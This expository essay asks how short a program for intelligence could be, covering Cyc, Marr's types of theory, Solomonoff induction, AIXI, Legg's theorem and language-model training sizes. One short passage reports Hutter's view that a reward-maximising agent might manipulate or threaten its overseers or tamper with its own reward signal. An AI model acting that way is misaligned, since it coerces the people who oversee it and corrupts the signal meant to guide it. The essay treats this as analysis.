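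The team wrote these statements, or assertions, in a formal language called CycL, so that a program could draw conclusions from them. Lenat and Marcus illustrate the method with the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The program has a description of the scene and six rules of thumb:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
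- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The program assumes that the person is *not* smiling and combines the statements two at a time. From the first two rules it concludes that people love their daughters, and it combines this with the description of the scene to conclude that this person loves this daughter. About half a dozen steps later it reaches a contradiction, so it rejects the assumption and answers that the person is smiling. It can also print its whole chain of reasoning. Because the rules hold only by default, the result is a strong argument but not a proof.

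Reasoning with six rules is easy, but with millions it is extremely slow. The Cyc team therefore added specialised reasoning programs, each fast at one kind of problem. One looks up chains of locations (Austin is in Texas, which is in the United States, and so on up to the Milky Way), and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these programs in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its reasoning to people who could do the task quickly and asked how they avoided so many steps, the same interview method used to build expert systems.

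Cyc also had a general theorem prover, used as a last resort, which could in principle handle any problem. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time. The team switched it off about ten years before the 2023 paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

Lenat kept raising his estimate of how much knowledge Cyc would need. In *CYC-O*, a 1994 WIRED interview, the interviewer pointed out that the estimate had gone from one million rules to two million and then four. Lenat replied that his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are" and that 20 to 40 million things would have to go in over the next decade. Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, but this took longer than he had predicted, required roughly 2,000 person-years of work and cost about $200 million.

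These figures are close to Turing's. Choosing three terms from a vocabulary of a million takes about 60 bits, so 30 million assertions would take about 1.8 × 10^9 bits even if each linked only three terms.

| | Turing's estimate (1950) | Cyc (1984–2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Team | 60 people | About 50 people |
| Duration | 50 years | About 40 years |
| Labour | 3,000 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
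| Size of the text | 10^9 bits | Roughly 2 × 10^9 bits |

Cyc nevertheless cannot play the imitation game. It can answer a great many questions whose answers nobody entered, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had. Medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic used it to search patient records by typing a question and choosing from pieces of a formal query that Cyc suggested. Lenat had planned for Cyc to teach itself by reading, but it never learned to read ordinary text well enough. *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), published by Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the project, still called understanding natural language "the next frontier". In 2023, people were still checking every new assertion by hand.

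Lenat did not regard Cyc as a failure. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for commercial use. Lenat and Marcus argue that Cyc, unlike language models, can trace each answer back to the assertions and rules that support it, and they propose combining the two approaches. Stephen Wolfram, who created Mathematica and also spent decades making knowledge computable, was sympathetic but thought that logic alone was too narrow a basis. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it himself.

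Davis (2016) wrote in *Evaluating CYC* that the AI community on the whole regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it the most notorious failure in the history of the field. Davis, who works on common-sense reasoning himself, complained mainly that nobody outside Cycorp could tell what Cyc could do. The company had published no systematic evaluation, and Davis suggested that the team choose a task on which Cyc visibly excelled.

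The secrecy makes it hard to say how far Cyc fell short, but too little effort probably wasn't the reason, since Lenat asked for 20 to 40 million items and got about that many. The project is stronger evidence against its central assumption, that enough hand-written common sense would enable a program to read, than against writing out intelligence by hand in general. Lenat's team tried only one approach, based on formal logic, and another notation might have captured the same knowledge in far fewer lines.

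### Problems without a compact theory

There may also be no simple way to write down what Cyc was meant to capture. The mathematician John von Neumann suspected the same of the brain. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he said that it is easier to describe what a simple automaton does than the automaton itself. For very complicated automata, he thought the reverse was true, and "the actual object is simpler than the literary description".

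Von Neumann's favourite example was visual analogy. A triangle is easy to define, but people also see triangles in figures with curved sides, figures with only the corners marked, and patches of shading. A list of everything that looks triangular would soon become unmanageable, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise. Von Neumann thought the shortest complete description of visual analogy might be a wiring diagram of the part of the brain that does it.

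A wiring diagram, together with a program that simulates it, describes the behaviour, so the behaviour's description length cannot be much greater than the diagram's. Von Neumann's claim is about a different kind of description, the kind Lenat's team was writing, which states what the machine does without saying how it is built. Von Neumann linked his claim to a theorem of Gödel's but admitted that he was twisting the theorem a little, so the claim is a conjecture when applied to the brain.

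David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on computer vision at MIT, argued in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977) that for some problems one can state what has to be computed, and why, separately from any method of computing it. He said that such problems have a Type 1 theory. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies. A short mathematical theory defines the transform, and engineers can compute it with various algorithms or even with lenses and laser light. Once somebody has found a Type 1 theory for a problem, nobody has to find it again.

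Other problems have only what Marr called a Type 2 theory. Many processes act at once to solve the problem, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". He suggested protein folding as a candidate. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds up under many influences. Only a few of these matter at any moment, but they are decisive, and which ones matter keeps changing. A simplified theory has to omit some influences, so it will go wrong when one of those becomes important. The most promising work in 1977 simulated the chain in detail until it settled into a shape. AlphaFold, a learned model that DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts most protein structures accurately without such a simulation, but it did not supply a compact theory of folding either.

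Marr's examples include two different reasons for the lack of a compact theory. The physical laws behind protein folding are few, so a program that applies them can be short, although it may take very long to run. In contrast, Marr thought that separating an object from its background in a picture requires many separate facts about how images relate to solid objects, and "one just has to sort them out one by one". A program would need to contain all those facts or some way of acquiring them. So if intelligence has only a Type 2 theory, its program could still be short, depending on which of these cases intelligence resembles.

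Marr suspected that English grammar was also Type 2, with rules that are more like useful conventions for turning thoughts into a string of words than deep principles of intelligence. In his own field, vision, an elegant theory had given way to a messy one. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if certain simple statistics differ, but he then found textures that differed in those statistics and still looked the same. Marr replaced the theory with a collection of grouping processes that had untidy details and seemingly arbitrary preferences, such as one for vertical and horizontal arrangements.

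Marr regarded the two types as ends of a spectrum, and he warned that researchers who fail to find a Type 1 theory can never be quite sure that none exists. A big program can even hide such a theory by burying the crucial decisions among many minor ones. The size of Cyc therefore does not show that common sense has no compact theory. He also held that a Type 2 program is interesting only if it works, since it may have no other virtue. By that standard, what Cycorp has published gives little reason to count Cyc as a success.

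### Artificial Addition

*Artificial Addition* (2007), a parable by the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a world in which everyone has missed a Type 1 theory. People there have evolved the ability to add but do not know how they do it. Their engineers build calculators by having experts type in sums one at a time, for numbers from zero to one hundred, so anyone who enters "two hundred plus two hundred" gets an error message. The leading experts predict that it will take at least a century for a calculator to add as well as a twelve-year-old.

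People in this world suggest different ways to build a machine that can add. Some want to store more sums, while others want the machine to learn sums by observing sets of apples or reading the Web. Others recommend imitating evolution, waiting for computers as powerful as the brain, or training neural networks to add without their creators ever understanding how they do it.

A table of sums lacks a general method for adding. A table for the numbers from zero to one hundred has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, and one for all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have nearly 10^20, but a child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length. Yudkowsky concluded that the calculators play back knowledge they cannot generate. He also wrote that "until you know your idea will work, it won't," and that clever ways of working around one's ignorance are no substitute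 for removing it.

One example from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl concerns a burglar alarm. If the alarm goes off, there has probably been a burglary, but news of a small earthquake nearby makes a burglary much less likely. Logicians had devised dozens of special logics for conclusions that new information can overturn. Pearl instead used diagrams showing which events influence which, with probabilities attached. Suppose that burglaries and earthquakes each occur on one day in a thousand, independently of each other. Suppose also that either one always sets off the alarm, and that nothing else does. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent. When the householder hears of the earthquake, it falls back to 0.1 percent, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Both changes follow from the general rules of probability,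 with no special rule for earthquakes.

Cyc's developers also found compact rules. Recording separately that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would have taken on the order of a hundred million assertions. Instead, they gave Cyc the biologists' classification of species and a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subdivision of the other. Compact rules can evidently capture some parts of intelligence, as they can addition, so someone who sees only a growing list of special cases may be missing such a rule.

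The parable has done badly as a prediction about research, because several of the suggestions Yudkowsky mocked turned out to work. Researchers trained large neural networks on text from the Web, and the resulting models hold conversations and do arithmetic, although nobody wrote out how they should do either. Researchers could therefore produce the behaviour without first finding its rule, but this does not settle whether a short rule for intelligence exists. A learned model might contain one that nobody has recognised, or it might contain a vast number of special cases.

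The parable also leaves out that common sense, unlike addition, requires facts about the world. Someone who knows how to carry can add any two numbers without further information, but nobody can work out from general principles that barns have roofs, that pens for writing are smaller than pens for sheep, or who is king of Sweden. Even Cyc's rule about species depends on a classification that biologists took centuries to compile. To behave sensibly in the world, a program has to contain such facts or get them from somewhere. A short rule therefore could not produce human-level behaviour by itself. It could at most be a rule for acquiring and using facts, like the one Turing hoped to write for his child machine.

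## Short programs for intelligence that assume unlimited computing power

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published AIXI, a rule for acquiring and using facts, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The rule fits on one line and has no built-in knowledge of particular things, such as horses or the English language. It assumes unlimited computing power, and no computer can carry it out. AIXI extends a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964.

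### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's method predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, which can encode text, pictures or measurements. It considers every program whose output begins with the observed bits and gives each one a weight of 2^(−length), where length is measured in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that print a 0 next.

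The weights come from imagining that someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. The probability that a random program prints something beginning with the data x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101 and only three programs fit it. (In reality, infinitely many do.)

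| Program | Length | Share of the weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate 0 and 1 for ever | 10 bits | 8/11 | 0 |
| Print 01 four times, then only 1s | 12 bits | 2/11 | 1 |
| Print 01 five times, then only 1s | 13 bits | 1/11 | 0 |

The predictor assigns a probability of 9/11, or 82 percent, to the next bit being 0. If it is 0, the predictor eliminates the second program. The other two programs output the same bit after that but different bits at the following step, where the alternating program has 8/9 of the remaining weight, or 89 percent.

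If the shortest program that prints a sequence has K bits, the method makes at most K wrong predictions on that sequence. Each time it predicts wrongly, the correct bit had at most half of the remaining weight behind it, so at least half of that weight is removed. The total weight starts at 1 or less and can never fall below 2^−K, because the shortest correct program is never removed. A sequence printed by a 1,000-bit program therefore causes at most 1,000 wrong predictions, however long it runs. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the corresponding result for sequences that involve chance. The predicted probabilities approach the true ones, provided that a program can compute the true ones.

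Hutter regards the method as a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) doubts that the preference for simplicity explains the method's guarantees. The argument about mistakes requires only that the correct program starts with some weight, so other ways of distributing the weight give similar guarantees.

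The method is not computable, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and there is no general way to identify them. A computer could run more programs for longer, and its estimates would eventually converge on the method's predictions, but nobody could tell how close they were at any point. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who uses a fixed rule for when to stop and make a prediction is using a different, computable method, which lacks the guarantee.

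### AIXI

Hutter wanted a theory of action as well as prediction. He observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems well enough for a computer to solve them. He offered AIXI as a definition.

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it outputs an action a_k and receives a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a number r_k, the reward. Its aim is to collect as much reward as possible up to a final cycle m. It chooses its action as follows:

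```
a_k = argmax  Σ    max     Σ   ...  max   Σ  (r_k + ... + r_m)  Σ  2^−ℓ(q)
       a_k   e_k  a_k+1  e_k+1      a_m  e_m                    q
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- The last sum is Solomonoff's. Each q is a program that could be the environment: given all the actions, past and planned, it prints exactly the percepts received so far and those imagined for the future. It counts with weight 2^−ℓ(q).
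- The bracket contains the total reward from now until the end.
- Each Σ over a percept e averages over what the environment might send back.
- Each max over a later action assumes that the agent will choose as well as possible when that cycle comes.
- The argmax picks the present action with the highest expected total.

The alternation of max and Σ works like exhaustive chess search, with an average over possible worlds in place of an opponent's best reply.

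The formula can lead an agent to explore even though no part of it mentions exploration, as a small example shows. An agent has two buttons, and the left one always gives a reward of 1. Two programs fit the evidence about the right one: a 10-bit program in which it gives 0 and a 12-bit program in which it gives 3. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one cycle left, the right button has an expected reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so the agent presses left. With ten cycles left, pressing left every time gives a total of 10. Trying the right button first reveals which program is correct and leads to a total of 9 with probability 0.8 or 30 with probability 0.2. The average is 13.2, so the agent tries the right button first.

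AIXI doesn't need built-in knowledge of the world either. Hutter suggests presenting this knowledge to the agent in the first few cycles, in any format that a short program can interpret. In principle, Lenat's team could have given AIXI an encyclopedia instead of writing 30 million assertions.

The theory measures how much experience an agent needs but not how much it computes. Hutter gives the example of RSA, a widely used cipher. Anyone can break RSA with a short program that tries all possible factors of the public key, but for a key of normal size the program would take impossibly long. Deciphering RSA messages is still easy for AIXI, because the program is short.

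Hutter argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, turned this idea into a measure of intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the reward that π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the environment's description length, so simple environments count most. AIXI has the highest possible score because the measure averages reward in the same way as AIXI's own formula. But AIXI does not earn the most in every environment, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*. A program written for chess would beat it at first, while AIXI was still learning the rules.

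The score also has little to do with how an agent works. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider the version in which later rewards count for less. In that version, a long enough finite table of AIXI's first moves, a counterpart to Block's conversation machine, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Other formulas have similar properties. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an agent called AIQI, which predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modelling the environment.

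### What it would cost to run

AIXI inherits the defect of Solomonoff's predictor, so Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run. AIXItl considers only programs of at most l bits that decide on each action within t steps. Every candidate has to state how much reward it expects, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest figure. To stop candidates from exaggerating, it admits only those that provably never claim too much. The procedure has four steps:

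1. Go through all possible proofs up to some length, and keep every program with a proof that it never overstates its expected reward.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for at most t steps.
4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest claim.

AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps for each decision. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is only slightly more text than Parisi's random number generator, 2^l is about 10^301. If every program may use a billion steps, one decision takes about 10^310 steps. A computer performing 10^18 steps a second would need some 3 × 10^284 years. For a program as long as Turing's estimate of 10^9 bits, 2^l has about 300 million digits. AIXItl must also search through proofs. It does this only once, but Hutter expects the search to take much longer than any realistic number of decisions,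 because proofs about a program are usually much longer than the program.

AIXItl ranks programs by the future reward they can justifiably claim. By that standard, it performs at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof that its claims are justified. If a program that meets these conditions outperforms people, AIXItl does too, apart from the enormous slowdown. The guarantee does not cover every capable program, since a program may act well without being able to prove anything about its future reward. Hutter conceded that he seemed to have moved the problem of AI "just to a different level", but stressed that only "(mere) computational questions" remained.

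He came closer to removing the slowdown for problems with an exact specification. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a single program that solves any such problem almost as fast as the best program that provably solves it. It divides its time between three jobs:

- It spends 10 percent going through all proofs, looking for ones which show that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit.
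- It spends another 10 percent calculating what those limits come to for the case at hand.
- It spends the remaining 80 percent running whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

If the best program p has a provable limit of t(x) steps on input x, Hutter's program finishes within

5 · t(x) + d · (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c.

The numbers d and c depend on p but not on x. Suppose an undiscovered method could be proved to multiply large tables of numbers much faster than any known one. Hutter's program would match that method's speed to within a factor of about 5 on sufficiently large tables.

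The constant c grows as 2^L · L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. By Hutter's estimate, even a 1,000-bit proof makes c roughly 10^309 steps, so c outweighs the factor of 5 for any table that fits into a computer. The program also needs an exact problem, so someone could give it the rules of chess but not the task of replying sensibly. Hutter writes that the result "does not help at all" for "poorly specified problems".

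In *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies this Definition*, Dobrev (2022) tried to provide both a definition and a program. The program is hopelessly inefficient. Dobrev had once told a colleague that if someone gave him such a program for AI, he would improve it until it ran on a real computer.

Dobrev measures an agent's success as the number of good observations minus the number of bad ones, divided by the length of the agent's life. The best policy has the highest average success over all worlds that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can generate, with simpler worlds counting more. No program can compute this policy. Dobrev defines AI as any computable policy that comes close enough to it.

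Dobrev's program first looks for the simplest Turing machines that reproduce everything the agent has experienced. So that the search ends, it gives a machine with k states at most 1,000 × k steps to produce each observation. It then uses all the machines it has found to look a fixed number of moves ahead, and picks the action with the best average result. The program always halts, but he calls it "practically unusable". There are more than 10^53 Turing machines with only five states and six symbols.

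Dobrev acknowledges that he cannot prove that his program gets close to the best policy, even when it looks very far ahead, or that his definition stays the same if worlds are described in another language. He also defines the distance between two policies without fixing how small it has to be, so the definition does not settle which programs count as AI.

Nobody disputes that programs of this kind are short. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, say that general learning algorithms with unlimited computing power "fit easily in 100 lines of Python". They take this as a sign that intelligence has at least some simple structure, but add that it does not show whether an equally general algorithm could run on realistic hardware, or whether such an algorithm would be simple. (Some theorists conjecture that even finding a human-like program is intractable.)

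Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Legg, compare AIXI with thermodynamics, which sets limits for engines but doesn't explain how to build a modern one. They suggest that training a large model to predict text is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method, though they grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's predictor is short and powerful but uncomputable, and no computable predictor is nearly as short and nearly as powerful. Legg proved this in 2006 in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* In his sense, a predictor "learns" a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Any computable predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits must itself have a description length of about n bits, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

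For any computable predictor p, the proof constructs a program that repeatedly runs p and prints the opposite of the bit it predicts. If p always predicts that the last bit will repeat, the program prints 0101 and so on. A more sophisticated predictor leads to a more complicated sequence, but p still gets every bit wrong. The program consists of p plus a few instructions, say 100 bits. If p can learn every sequence that a program of up to a million bits can print, this program must be longer than a million bits, because p fails to learn its output. So p must be longer than 999,900 bits.

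Legg also showed that such a predictor needs little more than n bits. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side. It has built in the number of these programs that go on printing forever, which takes about n bits to write down. Once that many programs have printed enough bits, the predictor can ignore the rest.

Solomonoff's predictor is much shorter than that and learns every computable sequence. This does not contradict Legg's proof, which requires a program that runs the predictor, waits for the answer and prints the opposite. No program can do this with Solomonoff's predictor, because no program can work out its answers. The sequence that would defeat it is therefore not computable, and Solomonoff never promised to predict such sequences. His formula is a short specification that no program can carry out. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the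 same kind of argument in 1963 to show that no computable method can detect every computable pattern.

A program for human-level learning may still be short despite this theorem, because Legg also proved that the difficulty comes only from sequences that take an extreme amount of computation to generate. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit some program prints within 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. After seeing n bits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit using the first program that fits the bits seen so far. Hardly any pattern that people encounter is likely to take more than 2^n steps to generate, so this predictor could probably learn nearly all of them, but it would be far too slow to use. To predict the 51st bit, it would need about 2^51 × 2^51 steps, or 5 × 10^30.

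Legg also concluded that every consistent formal system has a complexity limit, which he put at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems. For any level of complexity above that limit, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to that level. Such predictors exist, but nobody could verify within the system that they had found one. Legg expected that work on very general predictors would at some point have to become mainly experimental.

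### Dependence on the reference machine

Program lengths depend on the programming language, or in the theory's terms, on the universal machine that runs the programs. This has a limited effect on prediction, because switching to a machine that needs a 1,000-bit translator raises the limit on mistakes by at most 1,000. But 1,000 more mistakes may be a lot when there is little data. Sterkenburg notes that for any given sequence, two machines can lead to probabilities that differ by any factor.

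A bad choice of universal machine can keep AIXI from ever learning to act well. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which a very short program describes a world that behaves like the actual one while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives it no further reward if it ever deviates. Because the program is so short, AIXI assigns this world a high probability and follows the policy. The two worlds look identical to an agent that follows the policy, so AIXI never learns that deviating would not end its rewards. It deviates only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy.

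The policy can be any computable one. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. The machine can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although tossing a coin would get half right. The machine doesn't have to be very different from an ordinary one. Making ordinary programs about seven bits longer is enough to make AIXI follow the policy whenever it expects more than 1 percent of the maximum reward.

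The Legg–Hutter measure has the same weakness. AIXI can get almost the lowest possible score if the measure is defined with one machine and AIXI with another. For some choices of machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the top score. Hutter, who invented AIXI, concludes with Leike that it is a "relative theory".

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the approach by arguing that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that one can make any sequence long by putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, in front of it. This is a good reply for prediction but a weaker one for action, because an agent that obeys the threat will never see evidence against it, however much data it collects.

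According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists usually avoid the problem by proving only results that hold for every universal machine. But Leike and Hutter showed that the claim that AIXI is the best agent does not hold for every universal machine.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one simple reference machine and translate their programs into its language. This would prevent anyone from choosing a machine to favour their own theory. But agreeing on a machine is not evidence that what is simple on it is common in the world.

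Another idea is to average over all machines, but someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that averaging leads to the same family of predictors as choosing a single machine. Attempts to single out a "natural" machine have failed in a similar way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers accepting only machines that a reference machine can imitate with a short translator, but objects that the reference machine would still have to be chosen.

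One can also change the agent so that it sometimes tries actions that look bad. AIXI would then find out that the threat was empty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss a different method, which eventually does well on average whichever machine is used. However, the agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and some mistakes are irreversible. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard for such agents would be.

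The rigged machines are contrived, and an engineer using an ordinary programming language would probably not run into an empty threat of this kind. But the results still refute the claim that AIXI is free of assumptions. Sterkenburg concludes more generally that there can be no universal method of prediction. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much real-world data as possible and training a predictor on it.

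### An agent outside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but does not believe that the game is running the player's mind. Likewise, AIXI assumes that nothing in its environment can alter how it makes decisions. A real machine is part of the world, which can damage it, switch it off or rewrite its program.

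This is hard to fix because AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable. So none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI or another agent like it.

The obvious remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as part of the sequence to predict. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this can fail even in a simple environment that returns the agent's last action as its next percept. For certain sequences of actions, the predictor never learns this rule reliably. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever choose them. Adjusting the predicted probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for environments that do not involve chance.

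A more thorough repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. An agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because a computer could approximate it better and better over time. It still assumes unlimited computing, however. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the theory to several such agents in one world. The separation from the world therefore looks like a defect of the original formula that theorists are gradually fixing, though the fixes make the definition longer.

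### Where the reward comes from

AIXI's formula specifies how to maximise the reward r but not what produces r, so it leaves the agent's goal unspecified. The rules can supply the reward in chess, but not in translation or music. Hutter acknowledges that, except in special cases, nobody knows in advance what quantity an agent should maximise.

To get human-level performance out of AIXI, its makers would have to reward it for doing what people do well. This would be far easier than Cyc, because they would not need to write out the target behaviour. But AIXI would learn whatever earned the reward, which might not be what its makers intended. Hutter foresaw that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who hand out the rewards. He also considered an agent that tampers directly with its own reward signal. He thought AIXI would probably avoid this, as most people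 avoid hard drugs, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. But the formula does not guarantee this, because it counts survival only as a means to further reward. An agent that could tamper safely would have every reason to do so.

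## Writing a learning procedure instead of the behaviour

AIXI's formula is short because it relies on a search through all programs, which no computer could finish. The programs that train today's language models are also fairly short, but computers can finish running them. These programs adjust the numbers in one large formula until it predicts text well. Turing's plan for a child machine was similar, except that he expected a teacher to supply most of what the machine would learn.

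### How a language model is made

In *microgpt* (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses 200 lines of Python to train a very small language model on first names from a list of 32,033. The model then makes up new names, such as "karai" and "vialan".

It first gives each letter a number and adds a 27th symbol that marks where a name begins and ends. These 27 symbols are the model's tokens. In larger models, a token is usually a common word or a piece of a rarer one.

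The next part is the network layout, a formula that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for each of the 27 tokens that could follow. Karpathy uses a small version of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It represents each token as a list of 16 numbers, mixes in information from earlier tokens (a step called attention), processes the result further and converts it into probabilities. The formula has 4,192 weights, which all start at random values.

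The objective is to predict the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss is −log p. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. An untrained model gives all 27 tokens about the same probability, so its loss is about 3.3.

The program works out how a small increase in each weight would change the loss. Karpathy gives the example L = a × b + a, where a is 2 and b is 3. Raising a by 0.001 raises L by 0.004, so if L were the loss, the program would lower a. The program does this for all 4,192 weights at once, moves each slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next name. After 1,000 names, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss is around 2.37. The model now typically gives the correct token a probability of 9 percent, up from 4.

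A model trained this way on web pages and books can continue a document. To turn it into a chatbot, developers first train it further on selected example conversations, using the same objective. Then they give it tasks, and people, another model or an ordinary program grade its answers. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. As in AlphaZero's training, the developers specify how to score the result, and the model learns how to get a high score.

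| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Network layout, objective, rule for adjusting weights | Programmers write them |
| Training text | Many people wrote it, mostly for other purposes; developers collect and filter it |
| Example conversations | Developers select them or have them written |
| Graded tasks | Developers choose the tasks and the grader |
| Starting weights | A random number generator |
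| Final weights | Training |

How the finished model behaves depends on the final weights, and no programmer writes any of those.

### Sizes in bits

The 200 lines of microgpt contain roughly 9,000 characters, or 72,000 bits. Training uses only 1,000 of the names, about 56,000 bits of text. The weights take up 268,000 bits, because Python stores each one in 64 bits.

Karpathy has also published nanochat, a program that trains a small chatbot. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that the program has around 8,000 lines and that training can cost as little as $100, for four hours on a rented machine with eight specialised chips. One published nanochat model has 560,988,160 weights. Commercial models are far larger. Karpathy mentions hundreds of billions of weights and trillions of tokens of text, so the last row of the table assumes 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens.

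| | Program | Training text | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt | 7 × 10^4 bits | 6 × 10^4 bits | 3 × 10^5 bits |
| nanochat | 3 × 10^6 bits | 2 × 10^11 bits | 9 × 10^9 bits |
| Commercial model | Not public | 2 × 10^14 bits | 8 × 10^12 bits |

(The figures assume 40 characters per line for nanochat's program, 17 bits per token and 16 bits per weight for the two larger models, and 20 tokens of text per weight for nanochat.)

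From microgpt to nanochat, the program grows about 36-fold and the weights more than 30,000-fold. The nanochat program is about 3 million bits long, several hundred times shorter than the billion bits Turing expected his sixty programmers to write. Its weights take up nine times as much space as Turing's estimate, though the model converses much less well than he had in mind.

### Why the weight count overstates the description length

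Description length is the length of the shortest description, and a model can be described by its training program instead of a list of its weights. The program makes random choices, but they come from a random number generator with a fixed starting value, or seed. *How a GPT Works Line by Line* explains that microgpt sets the seed to 42 so that every run makes the same choices. Anyone with the program, the seed and the data in the right order can therefore reproduce the weights exactly, if the computers round numbers the same way. For microgpt, the program and the 1,000 names come to about 128,000 bits, less than half the size of the weights.

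For nanochat, this recipe is longer than the weights, because the training text is about twenty times their size. But the text can be compressed, and a technique called prequential coding does this well by using the model itself as it trains.

Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the same pictures, the same training program and the same seed. Only the sender has the labels that say what each picture shows. A standard result in information theory says that if both of them use a model that gives the correct label a probability of p, the sender can transmit it in about −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half and only 0.014 bits for 99 percent. They start with an untrained model, so the first labels are expensive. After each label, both train their copies of the model on everything sent so far, and later labels become cheaper. The total for N labels is

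L = Σ −log₂ p_i(y_i | x_i), summed from i = 1 to N,

where x_i is a picture, y_i is its label, and p_i is the model trained on the first i − 1 examples. The sender never transmits a weight. But once all the labels have arrived, the receiver can train the final model too, so the message describes both the labels and the model.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied this to two standard collections of pictures, retraining at intervals to save time:

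| | 60,000 handwritten digits | 50,000 small photos |
|---|---|---|
| Labels sent without a model | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| Labels sent by prequential coding | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |
| Weights of a comparable network, at 32 bits each | More than 8.6 million bits | More than 428 million bits |
| Accuracy of the prequential model on new pictures | 99.5 percent | 93.3 percent |

The networks had therefore learned something that fits into a few thousand or tens of thousands of bits, far fewer than their weights take up. They can also memorise randomly assigned labels, but no code can compress those labels because they have no pattern.

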